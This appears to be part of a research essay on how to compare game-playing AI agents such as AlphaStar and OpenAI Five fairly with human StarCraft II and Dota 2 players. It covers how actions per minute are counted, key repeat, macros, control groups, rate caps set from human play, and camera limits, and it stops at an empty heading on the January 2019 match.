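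Players use the term "rapid fire" for deliberately using key repeat, where a computer repeats a command while someone holds a key down. A Zerg player with thirty larvae can hold Z to turn them all into zerglings, as long as the minerals last. One press then triggers thirty commands, which the rule seems to forbid, but the player needs no special equipment. Key repeat can also raise a player's APM a great deal, so a limit based on human APM has to account for it.

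Other organisers and developers treat key repeat differently. Evo, a fighting game tournament, reverses Assembly's rule by prohibiting rapid fire and allowing any macro that a player can set up in the game's own controller menu, though it bans hardware macros. Frost Giant treated repeating keys as a normal part of Stormgate and fixed a fault that had stopped them from working properly when players trained units from one of the game's panels.

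Some organisers rely on inspecting players' equipment and settings. In 2019, the year of AlphaStar's ranked games, Blizzard's *WCS 2019 Circuit Event Rules* let professionals bring their own keyboards and mice, but tournament staff had to scan any USB drive that held a driver. ESL's *EWC SC2 Rulebook*, for the StarCraft II tournament at the 2024 Esports World Cup, required players to hand in their hotkey settings and drivers before the event. Organisers could also refuse any device they judged to give an unfair advantage. Insider Gaming's *StarCraft II Won't Be At EWC 2026* reported that the 2026 event had no real-time strategy games, so there is no newer version of the rulebook for that year.

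A keyboard can also help a player without sending extra commands. In August 2024 ESL (2024) banned Snap Tap and similar functions from its in-person events for the shooting game Counter-Strike. When a player presses the keys for left and right together, Snap Tap registers only the most recent one, which makes it easier to change direction cleanly. Each command still comes from a key the player pressed, so Assembly's rule of one command for each press wouldn't obviously exclude it. ESL also said that its online events would follow different rules until it could detect these functions, so a player could use Snap Tap in the online matches of a competition but not in the in-person ones.

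For StarCraft II, it seems reasonable to give the aided reference player key repeat but not macros, since Assembly allowed the first and banned the second. Devices like Snap Tap are harder to classify, but leaving them out probably makes little difference, because they were not the source of human players' speed in the records that researchers use.

### Automation that only the agent has

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent of 2018 and 2019, had help that no human player was allowed. Each player on a five-person Dota 2 team mainly controls one hero, buys items for it during the match and has a courier deliver them. OpenAI wrote scripts to buy the items and direct the couriers, so the agent didn't have to learn either task. A player who used such scripts in Assembly's StarCraft II tournament would break its rule against external programs that perform actions in the game.

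Some matches also used a simplified version of Dota 2. Canaan and colleagues report that each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas a normal team shared one that the enemy could kill. Players complained about this and other changes, and OpenAI dropped most of them before its agent faced professionals at the game's main tournament in August 2018. The agent lost, but a newer version beat OG, the world champions, in April 2019.

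Scripts of this kind were common in StarCraft research too. Vinyals and colleagues mention that some of the strongest earlier programs relied on handwritten sub-systems. This can be reasonable, since a team that wants to study combat may not care about purchases. But if a rally point counts as part of the game because the opponent has one too, the same argument doesn't cover a script that only the agent has. The list should put such scripts in a separate column, and a report of the result should mention them.

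The complaint that OpenAI Five played like a team with programmable mice was mainly about how it gave orders. It could name an ability and its target directly, set an exact position, and delay the action by one to four frames, which is finer timing than a person can manage. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, noticed that the agents interrupted enemy spells and combined their own in ways that looked impossible for people. Yet their reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a human's.

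The comparison with programmable mice is only partly right. A macro plays back the same inputs every time, whereas OpenAI Five chose the ability and target afresh for each action, which made it more capable than any macro. But one output replaced several inputs, which the macro rules are meant to prevent. The same is true of AlphaStar's actions.

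## Counting an agent's actions against a player's key presses

One AlphaStar action can replace several key presses, so nobody can compare a cap of 22 actions in five seconds with human speed without converting it first. Actions per minute (APM) is the obvious unit because StarCraft II computes it for both people and programs, but it doesn't exactly count key presses, and it can make a player without control groups look slower than one who has them.

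### What the game counts

Many research programs play StarCraft II through DeepMind's *PySC2*, the Python part of the research software that DeepMind and Blizzard developed together. Its documentation gives the game's counting rule:

| Input | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Command with a target, such as an attack or a new building | 2 |
| Command without a target, such as stopping or training a unit | 1 |
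| Right-click | 1 |
| Selecting units, or pressing a control group's key | 1 |
| Anything else, including moving the camera | 0 |

The rule mostly counts the player's physical inputs. Pressing A and then clicking on the ground counts as two actions, and so does clicking the Attack button and then the ground. Hotkeys therefore raise a player's APM only by letting the player fit more commands into a minute.

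Camera movements are the main inputs that the game doesn't count toward actions per minute (APM). The two players from earlier each make 300 inputs a minute, one with control groups and one without. The first player uses two inputs for each order, and both count, so the game shows 300 APM. The second player needs three inputs for each order, but the click that brings the soldiers into view only moves the camera, so the game shows 200 APM.

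Each order counts as two actions for both players, so halving their APM gives the correct number of orders per minute, 150 with control groups and 100 without. But researchers usually have recordings only of experts who use control groups. If a researcher assumes that an expert would keep up 300 APM without them, the estimate for the unaided player will be 150 orders a minute instead of 100.

Key repeat distorts the count in the other direction, since the game counts every command that one long press produces.

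Recordings display actions per minute (APM) and effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out ineffective actions. Each is shown as an average for the whole game and as a current figure for the last five seconds. Programs can read only the average APM through the programming interface, so a researcher checking a five-second limit has to calculate the short-term figure separately.

### What one agent action contains

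Vinyals and colleagues define an AlphaStar action as a choice of command type, the units to carry it out, a target, and when the agent will next look at the game and act. There are several hundred types of command. The units can be any subset of the agent's own, and the target can be a place on the map or a unit within the camera view. The agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* divides the same kind of action into seven parts. It separates target units from target points, and adds a repeat count and a switch that queues commands as the Shift key does. The agent fills in the parts in a fixed order, with the command before the units, so it chooses Repair and then the workers to do it. A player has to select the workers first, then choose Repair, then click on the damaged building. An attack elsewhere can interrupt the player between any two of those inputs,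 whereas the agent's choices reach the game together.

The list of commands in PySC2 partly reflects how players use the keyboard. In the game, each type of Zerg unit that can hide underground has its own burrow ability, but a player burrows a mixed army with one key. DeepMind merged these abilities into a single command because it would otherwise have been hard for an agent with limited APM to burrow a whole army at once.

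An agent's choice of when to act next doesn't correspond to any key. AlphaStar observed the game every 370 milliseconds on average, which allows about 160 actions a minute.

### Converting the 2019 limit

A cap of 22 agent actions in five seconds comes to 264 a minute. If each action selects units and gives them a command with a target, the game counts one action for the selection and two for the command, and would show 792 APM. In a footnote to its October 2019 announcement, DeepMind likewise describes one agent action as a selection, an ability and a target, and says it counts as up to three actions on the game's counter.

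Many of an agent's actions add fewer than three to its APM. Selecting a building and training a soldier counts as 2, so an agent that did nothing else would reach at most 528 APM. Camera movements add nothing to APM, but DeepMind counted each one among AlphaStar's 22 actions, so an agent that spent a quarter of its actions on the camera could reach at most 594 APM. The PySC2 documentation recommends counting camera movements because an agent could otherwise cheat by moving the camera very fast.

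The counter can also record more actions for an agent than for a player who gives the same order. A player who sends a stored group somewhere presses a number key and right-clicks, which counts as 2. An agent that selects the group and uses the move command by name is counted as taking 3 actions, because the selection counts as 1 and a command with a target counts as 2.

AlphaStar's average was far below 792. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which compares AlphaStar with an agent Tencent built to play Zerg, reports that AlphaStar averaged 259 APM as Zerg. Dividing that by 160 actions a minute gives about 1.6 on the APM counter for each action. This figure is rough because the 160 isn't specific to Zerg, but it suggests that multiplying by three greatly overstates what the agent usually did.

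Vinyals and colleagues call the conversion between an agent's actions and a player's key presses "non-trivial". They also point out that a program's actions are hard to compare with a person's because the program can precisely carry out a different action at every step. A person's fastest bursts usually consist of one repeated input, so 600 actions per minute from a program can contain far more decisions than the same rate from a player.

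### Repeated commands

AlphaStar's peak rate was well above 792 APM. Han and colleagues report a maximum of 1,192 APM and 823 EPM when it played Zerg. The period over which the peak was measured may partly explain this, since an agent can use all 22 of its actions in the first second of a five-second window. But the agent could probably also exceed 792 APM over the full five seconds, because one action can contain several identical commands.

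*AlphaStar Unplugged* explains the "repeat" argument. The game runs at 22.4 steps per second, and a player who presses a key very fast can sometimes issue the same command more than once in a single step. The argument therefore lets the agent repeat some commands up to four times in a step. It is mainly useful for producing many Zerg units.

If the agent selects some larvae and repeats the command for zerglings four times, that counts as five actions. Doing this 22 times in five seconds would count as 110 actions, or 1,320 APM, which is more than the 1,192 that AlphaStar reached. The cap covered 22 "non-duplicate" actions, so repeats presumably didn't count toward it. The figures for the other races fit this explanation too. AlphaStar's maximum EPM was 571 as Terran and 587 as Protoss, and neither race benefits much from repeating a command.

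Human players benefit even more. In the same set of games, Vinyals and colleagues recorded a maximum of 4,166 EPM for a human Zerg player, which is 69 effective actions a second, or about three per game step. Nobody presses keys that fast, so key repeat must account for most of these actions.

The repeat argument clearly gives an agent a built-in aid, though a modest one. To turn thirty larvae into zerglings, a player holds down one key. An agent needs eight actions with the repeat argument and thirty without it, which would use up its whole allowance for nearly seven seconds on a single decision. Since the decision is the same in all three cases, it seems reasonable to allow the repeats.

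### Picking three soldiers out of twelve

The agent's way of selecting units is much harder to justify. Suppose twelve soldiers are fighting in a clump and the player wants the three who are badly hurt to retreat. Clicking on a soldier selects it, and holding Shift while clicking adds another to the selection (Game Informer, 2010). The player clicks on the first hurt soldier, Shift-clicks on the other two, and right-clicks on a spot behind the lines. That takes four inputs, not counting the Shift key, and the game also counts four.

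If the three soldiers were already in their own control group, the player would need only the number key and the right-click, but would have had to know in advance which three were going to be hurt. After clicking on the three once, the player can store them as a group with one extra input, and each later order to them then takes two inputs instead of four. This saves inputs overall from the second order onwards, provided that the same three soldiers still need to move together.

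AlphaStar names the three soldiers and the destination in one action, whichever three they are.

In five seconds of battle, a player who makes 300 inputs a minute has 25 inputs, enough for six such retreats by clicking or twelve with groups that happen to be ready. AlphaStar's cap allows 22 retreats in the same time. To match that by clicking, a player would need 88 inputs, or 1,056 APM, while the game would show at most 792 for the agent. The counter adds 1 for every click a player needs to make a selection, but only 1 in total when the agent makes the same selection, however awkward it is.

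Players do have some shortcuts. They can select the three soldiers with a single box if the soldiers stand together with nobody else between them. Nebu explains that Ctrl-clicking or double-clicking a unit selects others of its type. But no shortcut selects the soldiers who are nearly dead, which is often what a player in a battle would like most.

DeepMind in effect gave AlphaStar a perfect control group for every possible subset of its units, and forming these groups took no extra actions. The groups never go out of date, because the agent can name a different set when soldiers die or reinforcements arrive. An aided reference player has ten stored groups and has to maintain them. Even if AlphaStar made little use of this freedom, as Vinyals and colleagues think, no one would count it as a built-in aid, so supporters of the aided reference have as much reason to object to it as supporters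 of the unaided one.

### Selecting and commanding in one step

An agent gains one advantage from choosing units freely and another from selecting and commanding them in a single action. An agent that could select only stored groups, but could command them in the same action, would have only the second advantage. Han and colleagues call selecting and commanding in one step a "superhuman capability", although their own agent, TStarBot-X, can do it too.

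An earlier version of the agent had to select units in one step and command them in a later one, as a person does. When it had learned only from human recordings, the game counted about half of its actions as effective. In the version that combined selection and command, the proportion was 80 to 85%. At 300 APM, those proportions give about 150 and at least 240 effective actions a minute. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, since other things may have changed between the versions, but the gap is large and has a simple explanation. A selection is seldom useless when it comes with a command, but a separate selection may have no command after it or may pick units that were already selected.

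EPM is therefore less neutral than it seems. It usefully excludes a player's wasted key presses, but an agent of this kind has few opportunities to waste any. If an agent and a player have the same EPM, the player is probably pressing more keys to reach it.

### The 64-unit limit

These agents can command fewer units at once than a player can. In both *AlphaStar Unplugged* and TStarBot-X, an action can select at most 64 units, so an agent needs two actions to send off a hundred zerglings. A player can store them all under one key and send them off together with two inputs. This should rarely make much difference outside games with very large armies of small units.

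The limit comes from how the agents build a selection. The network picks up to 64 units, one at a time, taking into account those it has already picked. In TStarBot-X, a special choice ends the list. To pull three hurt soldiers out of a clump, the network makes three picks, much as a player makes three clicks, but the whole list counts as part of one action under the rate cap. The agent's design doesn't require this, so the people who set the cap could have counted every pick instead.

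Han and colleagues also tried other designs. In one, the network decided about each unit independently and often left out a few that it should have included. In another, which relied on the positions of units on the map, the trained agent preferred to command units standing close together and hardly ever controlled one or two on their own, which is much more like a person dragging boxes. The interface allowed free selection in every case, so how much an agent uses it also depends on the network's design. A rule about selection is still safer than relying on how a network tends to select units, which may change with the next design.

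### What control groups cost a player

An agent like AlphaStar can do without the keys that people press to assign and recall control groups. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, analysed one game from each of 3,360 players, from the lowest league to full-time professionals. On average, the players recalled a control group 23 times a minute and assigned units to one twice a minute, which together made up about a fifth of the 117 actions per minute (APM) that the game counted.

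The average hides very large differences between players. *Master Maker* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) compared the leagues using recordings that players had uploaded to a website and, for Grandmasters, recordings from a 2013 professional tournament. The table shows the paper's medians, converted to presses per minute. The first column of figures covers all control-group presses after the first two minutes of a game, and the second covers only presses that change what is in a group during a battle.

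| League | Control-group presses a minute | Changes to groups a minute, in battle |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 1 | 0 |
| Gold | 9 | 0.2 |
| Diamond | 29 | 1.3 |
| Master | 54 | 2.8 |
| Grandmaster | 114 | 5.8 |

Thompson and colleagues also tested which measures best told players of different levels apart. Assigning and recalling control groups ranked second and third among 15 measures for distinguishing Diamond players from professionals, but only seventh and sixth for distinguishing Bronze players from Gold. The study shows how far an expert without control groups would be from any existing expert, but it can't show that control groups make anyone better at the game.

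*Characterizing Human vs Machine Gameplay in StarCraft II* (Peters, Esfandiari and West) examined recordings of people playing against AlphaStar and other programs, and found that none of the programs used control groups, in or out of battle.

As a rough comparison, a Grandmaster who makes 300 APM and uses 114 of them on control groups can give at most 186 orders a minute, even if every remaining input is a right-click that gives an order. AlphaStar's cap allows 264, which the player would need at least 378 APM to match. AlphaStar's average of about 160 actions a minute is within the player's range, so the difference matters mainly in bursts.

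Some of the 114 presses are checks rather than preparation for an order. Huang and colleagues found that Grandmasters selected their production buildings through control groups about 80 times a minute outside battles and 43 times a minute during them. They suggest that players do this partly to see whether a building is about to fall idle. One player described constantly pressing 5 and 6 to check a Zerg queen's energy. AlphaStar gets the same information from its list of units without using an action. Converting human APM into agent actions therefore gives the agent actions for checks it never has to make.

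Other presses have no immediate purpose. In the first minutes, when professionals have one building and a few workers, they cycle through their groups at hundreds of APM. Huang and colleagues compare this to an athlete's warm-up and think it may help, at least for experts. Peters and colleagues found two Master-league players who averaged about 700 APM, and peaked at up to 1,479, while cycling through groups of buildings several times a second. They suspect that software was pressing the keys. EPM is supposed to filter out redundant selections, but it may not catch a cycle of 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, because every press changes the selection.

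The last column of the table is perhaps the most useful for judging free selection. Even Grandmasters change their groups only about once every ten seconds in battle. The clicks that select the units add to that, but the total is still small beside several hundred APM. Players mostly lack the foresight to store the right soldiers, so lowering AlphaStar's cap by six actions a minute to account for the groups it never had to form would hardly reduce its advantage.

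### Charging for each selection

A better correction would count each of the agent's selections as the number of inputs a player would need to make it. For a player without interface aids, a program could work out the fewest clicks and boxes that select exactly those units. Selecting the three hurt soldiers would take three inputs, plus one for the right-click, so an agent with 25 inputs in five seconds could order six retreats, the same as the player. Sending all twelve would take two inputs, because one box covers them. The program would also have to count the inputs needed to bring units onto the screen, which APM leaves out.

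If every unit the network selects counted as one input, selecting an army of forty would count as forty inputs, whereas a player can often select the same army by dragging one box, even without control groups. This method would be easier, though, since the agent already produces the list of selected units.

For an aided reference, the number of inputs to count also depends on which groups the player has stored. The program would have to keep ten groups for the agent, count one input for selecting any of them, and count everything else as if it were selected by clicking. Somebody would also have to decide what a sensible player would keep in those groups, and there is no standard answer. Huang and colleagues could identify individual experts from their control-group habits with 96% accuracy, in a sample where some players had contributed only two games. It would be simpler to make the agent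 store its own groups and count the key presses needed to store each one.

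## Setting a rate cap from human play

One way to set a rate cap is to measure how fast good players act and stop the agent from going faster. The measured rate includes number-key presses and key repeat, which come from using the interface aids. An agent like AlphaStar needs neither, so under this cap it can use those actions for fighting instead.

### The cap of December 2018

AlphaStar played its first matches against TLO and MaNa under four limits. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, listed them in an online Q&A in January 2019 and said the values came from human statistics.

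| Stretch of time | Limit, as a rate per minute | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

DeepMind's software ignored any action beyond these limits. Vinyals explained that the limits applied to agent actions, each of which the game can count up to three times. Fifty agent actions in five seconds could therefore show as 1,800 APM. Viewers saw the counter pass 1,000 during battles, but this didn't necessarily mean the agent had exceeded its limit.

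The shortest limit covered five seconds, so it would have allowed the agent to do nothing for four seconds and take all 50 actions in the fifth. The network took about 50 milliseconds to compute an action. If it computed them one at a time, it could manage about 20 a second and needed two and a half seconds for all 50. By comparison, a player making 600 inputs a minute makes ten a second, enough for five orders with control groups.

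The longer limits did restrain the agent over a whole fight. After two full bursts within ten seconds, it had used its 100 actions and had to wait. DeepMind's later cap of 22 actions in five seconds allows 264 a minute, not far below the original 300, so it mainly reduced the bursts.

In his answer, Vinyals did not say which players the statistics described, or whether the team had converted those players' key presses into agent actions. If the team had not, the agent was allowed 50 complete orders where the humans had made 50 inputs.

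### What the fast players were doing

DeepMind published average speeds with the results in January 2019. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, MaNa 390 and TLO 678, which made the agent look like the slowest of the three. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and key bindings that remove units from control groups and add them to others. Most of the gap between TLO and the agent may therefore have come from his keyboard set-up.

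MaNa really was pressing keys at his fastest, but those presses did very little. Korzekwa examined the second game between MaNa and AlphaStar in five-second stretches and found that MaNa peaked at 615 APM and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably won the game, while moving units separately, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and lifting others off the ground with a special ability.

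Korzekwa then tried the same kind of switching in a game against StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent. It raised Korzekwa's average from 50 APM in an earlier game to 130, and the two games went about equally well. The extra presses made up more than half the count and seem to have achieved nothing, though this was only one game of each kind and Korzekwa didn't keep up the extra presses during combat.

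Korzekwa found a more productive example in the play of Serral, a top Zerg professional, who averaged 600 APM over ten seconds while finishing two battles and looking after his base. About a third of those 100 actions were repeated commands, like those key repeat produces, to turn larvae into roaches and hydralisks, two kinds of Zerg soldier. Korzekwa stresses that the stretch was still difficult to play, but it contained far fewer than 100 decisions.

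A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Korzekwa's article argued that players can click on predetermined spots much faster than they can work out what to do next, and that professionals are good mostly because they decide quickly. If so, MaNa's 615 APM measures how fast his fingers move, and a cap based on it would let an agent make decisions as fast as MaNa can tap two keys.

The same argument can count against a tight cap. If quick decisions are part of the skill, an agent held to a human number of decisions can't show that it is better at making them quickly. This limitation is acceptable if the aim is to find out whether each decision is better.

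### Speed in and out of combat

To learn how fast people act in battle, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on an online forum which professionals were exceptionally fast, and collected 51 recordings of their tournament games. Korzekwa kept 15 after excluding those that were too old to open or that repeated a player, a map or a pairing of races. For each player, Korzekwa noted the three highest five-second peaks in action rate and watched the recording to judge whether the player was mainly fighting then, and also added two to four stretches that were definitely combat.

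Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, with a few going much higher. The highest combat peaks all seemed to include production orders or needless clicks, and Korzekwa wasn't confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 without them. One player won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

In each of its wins against MaNa, AlphaStar reached a peak of at least just under 500 actions per minute (APM). It averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and six times it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds. Korzekwa concluded that the agent's speed had probably influenced the match substantially.

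The 2018 limit of 600 actions per minute over five seconds was therefore close to a real human peak, but people reach that peak outside combat, while producing units or idly switching between control groups. AlphaStar had little need to do either quickly, and Korzekwa thought it saved much of its allowance for decisive battles.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Korzekwa lists. Korzekwa isn't an expert player and judged by eye what counted as combat. The replay program also placed some events a few seconds off, which could move them into a different five-second stretch. Fixed stretches can also split a burst. Forty actions in two seconds would count as 480 APM if they all fell within one stretch, but as 240 APM in each of two stretches if they were split evenly. The study's use of exceptionally fast players matters less, since it should have made the human figures too high and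 AlphaStar's advantage too small.

A bigger difficulty in setting a cap is that APM can be measured in different ways. Korzekwa's program gave MaNa an average of 270 APM in the second game, whereas DeepMind's average for him was 390. The figures cover different games, and the program may not count targeted commands twice, as StarCraft II does, or may use a different clock. Sc2gears' *APM Types*, the documentation for another replay program, explains that the game's internal clock runs about 1.4 times as fast as a real one at the usual speed, so the same play gives a lower rate per game minute than per real minute. These differences don't affect the comparison between MaNa and AlphaStar, because the same program measured both, but the numbers can't be used directly as a cap.

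### DeepMind's replies

DeepMind's announcement attributed the wins to better decisions rather than a higher click rate. As evidence, it cited a new version of the agent that had a camera limit and had become almost as strong as the version without one. This comparison tested how much the agent needed to see, but provided little evidence of how fast it needed to act. MaNa thought the games had contained few crucial decisions, and that the agent had therefore won through its mechanics.

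Critics had complained about AlphaStar's bursts of actions. Vinyals replied that the agent wasted many of its actions. It had picked up habits from the human recordings, such as repeating a move order for no reason, so its EPM was well below its APM. That is a fair point about the average, but DeepMind's clarification acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players. An agent that does little between battles can have a modest average and still overwhelm its opponent during each battle.

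Vinyals promised to take the criticism into account, and DeepMind tightened the cap before the ranked games. Korzekwa looked at recordings from people who believed they had met the new version. In those games, the opponent never exceeded 380 APM, and its peaks came outside combat.

### What "effective" leaves in

Vinyals and colleagues later published the speeds of AlphaStar and human players in the ranked games. They measured speed in effective actions per minute (EPM), which should exclude idle presses like MaNa's. The 99.9th percentile is the rate a player exceeded in only one measurement in a thousand.

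| Race | Player | Average EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average action rates are slightly higher than the humans', but its peak rates are lower with every race. Vinyals and colleagues cite the lower peaks to defend their limits.

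The human peaks should be interpreted with some caution. Zerg players averaged only 18% higher APM than Terran players, but their maximum was nearly five times as high. *Carefully Structured Compression* (2024), which describes a large collection of StarCraft II recordings, also reports higher APM for Zerg players than for the other races. Zerg players' peaks are probably so high because they use key repeat on their larvae.

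The maximum of 4,166 therefore suggests that EPM hardly filters out key repeat. Each repeated command transforms another larva, so it has an effect and there is no reason to discard it. Sc2gears has its own definition of effective actions, which is stricter in some respects. It discards a move or attack order repeated within about 0.4 seconds, and a switch away from a group within a quarter of a second if the player gave no order. But its list of suspicious repeats doesn't include ordinary production commands. It drops those that the game marks as failed, while the successful ones from a long key press would still count.

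A maximum is a poor basis for a cap because one person with unusual settings can determine it. Korzekwa notes that a player can get more than 100 key repeats a second, or 6,000 APM, by changing computer and keyboard settings. The Terran 99.9th percentile is a better guide, since Terran players have less use for key repeat. AlphaStar's figure is 487 APM, 27% below the human figure of 671. This supports the defence, but the margin is much smaller than the Zerg maximums suggest.

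### Two caps from the same records

One agent action is roughly one order, so a cap measured in agent actions should be based on a count of human orders. A researcher could get that count by taking the full list of commands in each recording and merging every run of repeated production commands into one. The agent's repeats should then not count toward its cap either. If the reference player isn't allowed to use key repeat, each repeat should count for both the player and the agent.

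The researcher could then delete the idle switches between groups, which produce no orders. Some repetition is useful, though, so it would be safer to delete only clearly useless actions. In the original StarCraft, according to Liquipedia, a repeated command is more likely to get through a poor internet connection. In StarCraft II, according to Sc2gears, a second move order makes the game recalculate the route, which can get a unit to its destination sooner. The researcher should also avoid relying on the game's own APM and EPM labels in old recordings, since Blizzard had them the wrong way round from version 1.4.3 to version 1.5, according to Sc2gears.

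The remaining selections did lead to orders. An agent action already includes a selection, so a number-key press and the right-click after it should count as one order. Even with the number-key presses deleted, the recording still contains the orders that control groups made possible, so counting the remaining actions gives the cap for an aided reference player, not for one without control groups.

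For an unaided reference, the researcher has to estimate how many orders the same player would have had time to give without the aid. If the soldiers are off the screen, an order without control groups takes three inputs instead of two. If they are already in view and stand together, the player can drag a box around them and right-click, which takes two inputs, the same as with a control group. Recordings include screen movements as well as commands, so the researcher can tell these cases apart. Thompson and colleagues used screen movements to work out where players were looking when they acted.

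Korzekwa's combat peaks of 200 to 350 APM equal about 17 to 29 recorded actions in five seconds. In the table, each action counts as one input, and every order is assumed to need a new selection.

| Reference player | Inputs per order | Orders in five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aided | 2 | 8 to 15 |
| Unaided, soldiers in view | 2 | 8 to 15 |
| Unaided, soldiers off the screen | 3 | 6 to 10 |

These figures are rough and could be too low, because a player who gives several orders in a row to the same soldiers doesn't have to select them again. If Korzekwa's program used the game's clock, all the figures should be about 40% higher, which would put the aided player at 12 to 20.

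Even so, the table suggests that the choice of reference player matters little in a battle that fits on one screen. It matters more when the player has soldiers fighting in two places or has to keep production going during a battle. A cap based only on single battles would leave out most of the benefit players get from control groups.

If AlphaStar used a quarter of its later cap of 22 actions to move the camera, it had about 16 left for orders. That is close to the top of the aided range and well above the range for an unaided player whose soldiers are off the screen. On these figures, DeepMind's cap was slightly generous for an aided expert, even without counting the agent's ability to select any units.

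A researcher who counts the agent's camera movements should also count the reference player's. One of the counts in Sc2gears includes camera jumps to another part of the map, but not scrolling at the edge of the screen. Vinyals said that recorded games have two or three times as many moves when camera movements are included.

### Whether combat needs its own cap

A single cap set from raw APM figures will be wrong for either fighting or base management. A cap of 600 lets the agent fight about twice as fast as most professionals, and a cap of 300 is well below what they record while managing their bases.

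Much of that gap may disappear once the researcher removes repeated commands from the records. Serral's 100 actions in ten seconds then fall to about 67, or about 34 in five seconds. At two inputs per order, that makes 17 orders, slightly above the top of the combat range. MaNa's peak falls to almost nothing. Two examples don't prove much, but they suggest that a single cap of about 15 orders in five seconds, not counting camera movements, could serve for both combat and production.

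A separate combat cap would also need a definition of combat. Korzekwa found it hard to say when a player was mainly fighting, since the fastest stretches mixed battle orders with production. Classifying individual commands would be easier. Sc2gears classes most commands that spend or recover resources as macro, along with selections that contain only buildings, and treats nearly everything else as micro. A cap on micro commands could apply throughout the game, so nobody would have to decide when a battle had begun, though it would also count the few orders that send scouts across the map.

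The length of the period over which orders are counted probably matters more than the type of command. A cap of 15 orders in five seconds still lets an agent give all 15 in the first second. *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* avoided such bursts by letting its agents act only once every eight game steps, or about 180 times a minute, a rate it describes as reasonable for intermediate players. But this also rules out humanlike bursts, and the paper notes that professionals often exceed 500 APM for short periods. Adding a one-second cap to the five-second one would be a compromise. Korzekwa's figures cover five-second periods, so someone would have to measure the recordings again to set the shorter cap.

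Limits over longer periods matter too, because people rarely reach their peak rates, while an agent can stay at its cap. Korzekwa estimates that a very fast player can average well over 300 APM for several minutes. With control groups, 300 APM comes to 150 orders a minute, well below the 264 that AlphaStar's later cap allowed. AlphaStar didn't use its full allowance on average, but another agent under the same cap could. The 2018 cap was too loose in short bursts, but setting limits over periods of different lengths was a good idea.

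Caps set from human play won't make an agent's play as varied as people's. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports preliminary results from another real-time game, in which players fire a main engine and side engines. Unconstrained agents acted at a rate no person could sustain, and they differed from people 6.2 times as much as people differed from one another. Human-like constraints reduced this to about 3.5 times, but the constrained agents still fired the main engine for much more uniform lengths of time than people did. The remaining differences matter most to researchers who want an agent to pass for a person. A fair match only requires that the agent can't give more orders than its opponent could.

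## Limiting the camera

A rate cap limits how many orders an agent gives, but not how much of the map it can watch while giving them. A person sees only one screen in detail, so a player steering a battle may not notice raiders killing workers at home. A camera limit should put the agent in the same position. But players also have aids for this problem, some of which let them command units that are off screen.

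### Seeing and acting beyond the screen

The table gives the cost of each aid in inputs, leaving out the Ctrl key that a player holds to save a position.

| Aid | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the minimap | 1 | The view moves to that place |
| Saved camera position | 1 to save, 1 to recall | The view moves, and the same units stay selected |
| Pressing a control group's key twice | 2 | The view moves to the group and selects it |
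| Backspace | 1 for each base in the cycle | The view moves to a base |
| Space bar | 1 | The view moves to the latest warning |
| Control group, then right-click on the minimap | 2 | Off-screen units move, and the view stays put |

According to Dignitas' *Screen Saving Feature In Starcraft 2*, a guide on an esports team's site, a player can save up to eight camera positions. Recalling one moves the view without changing the selection, as a player notes in *SC2-style camera hotkeys*, a request for the same feature in Age of Empires II. Pressing a building's control group twice also moves the view, but it selects the building, so a player who wants to send soldiers there has to select them again. It also works only where the player has something in a group. Another Dignitas guide gives the example of an enemy landing soldiers at an empty edge of the base. The player can scroll there by pushing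 the pointer against the side of the screen, but that takes time.

The game warns the player by playing a sound and marking the place on the minimap. Receiving the warning takes no input, but moving the camera there to look does.

The last aid in the table is the most powerful, because it lets the player give an order without looking away from the battle. Training a soldier at an off-screen barracks also takes two inputs. But players cannot place a building or pick out a particular enemy through the minimap, so they still have to move the view for those tasks.

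### The whole map in December 2018

AlphaStar needed none of these aids when it beat TLO and MaNa. Through the raw interface, it received the attributes of all its own units and of every enemy unit visible to them, anywhere on the map. The fog of war still applied. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), on the players' site TL.net, compares this to zooming out as far as possible, not to using a map hack, a cheat that removes the fog.

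Vinyals said in his online Q&A that the reason was mostly computational. A game lasted about 1,000 actions without camera movements, and two to three times as many with them. In a ten-minute game, that is 100 to 200 camera movements a minute, though he added that people make many unnecessary ones.

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar still had a kind of focus, since it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO. But those switches were changes in where the agent acted, not in what it could see. AlphaStar could still see a battle while it managed its base, whereas MaNa lost sight of the battle when he turned to his.

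Korzekwa thinks the wide view was probably a significant advantage. The agent didn't have to use actions to look around, as people do, and it could more easily control units in several places at once, which AlphaStar did very effectively against MaNa. In Korzekwa's informal survey, 20 respondents rated camera control and peak speed as the most important of 12 possible factors in those games. The survey is weak evidence because many respondents were Korzekwa's friends and colleagues.

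### The January 2019 match

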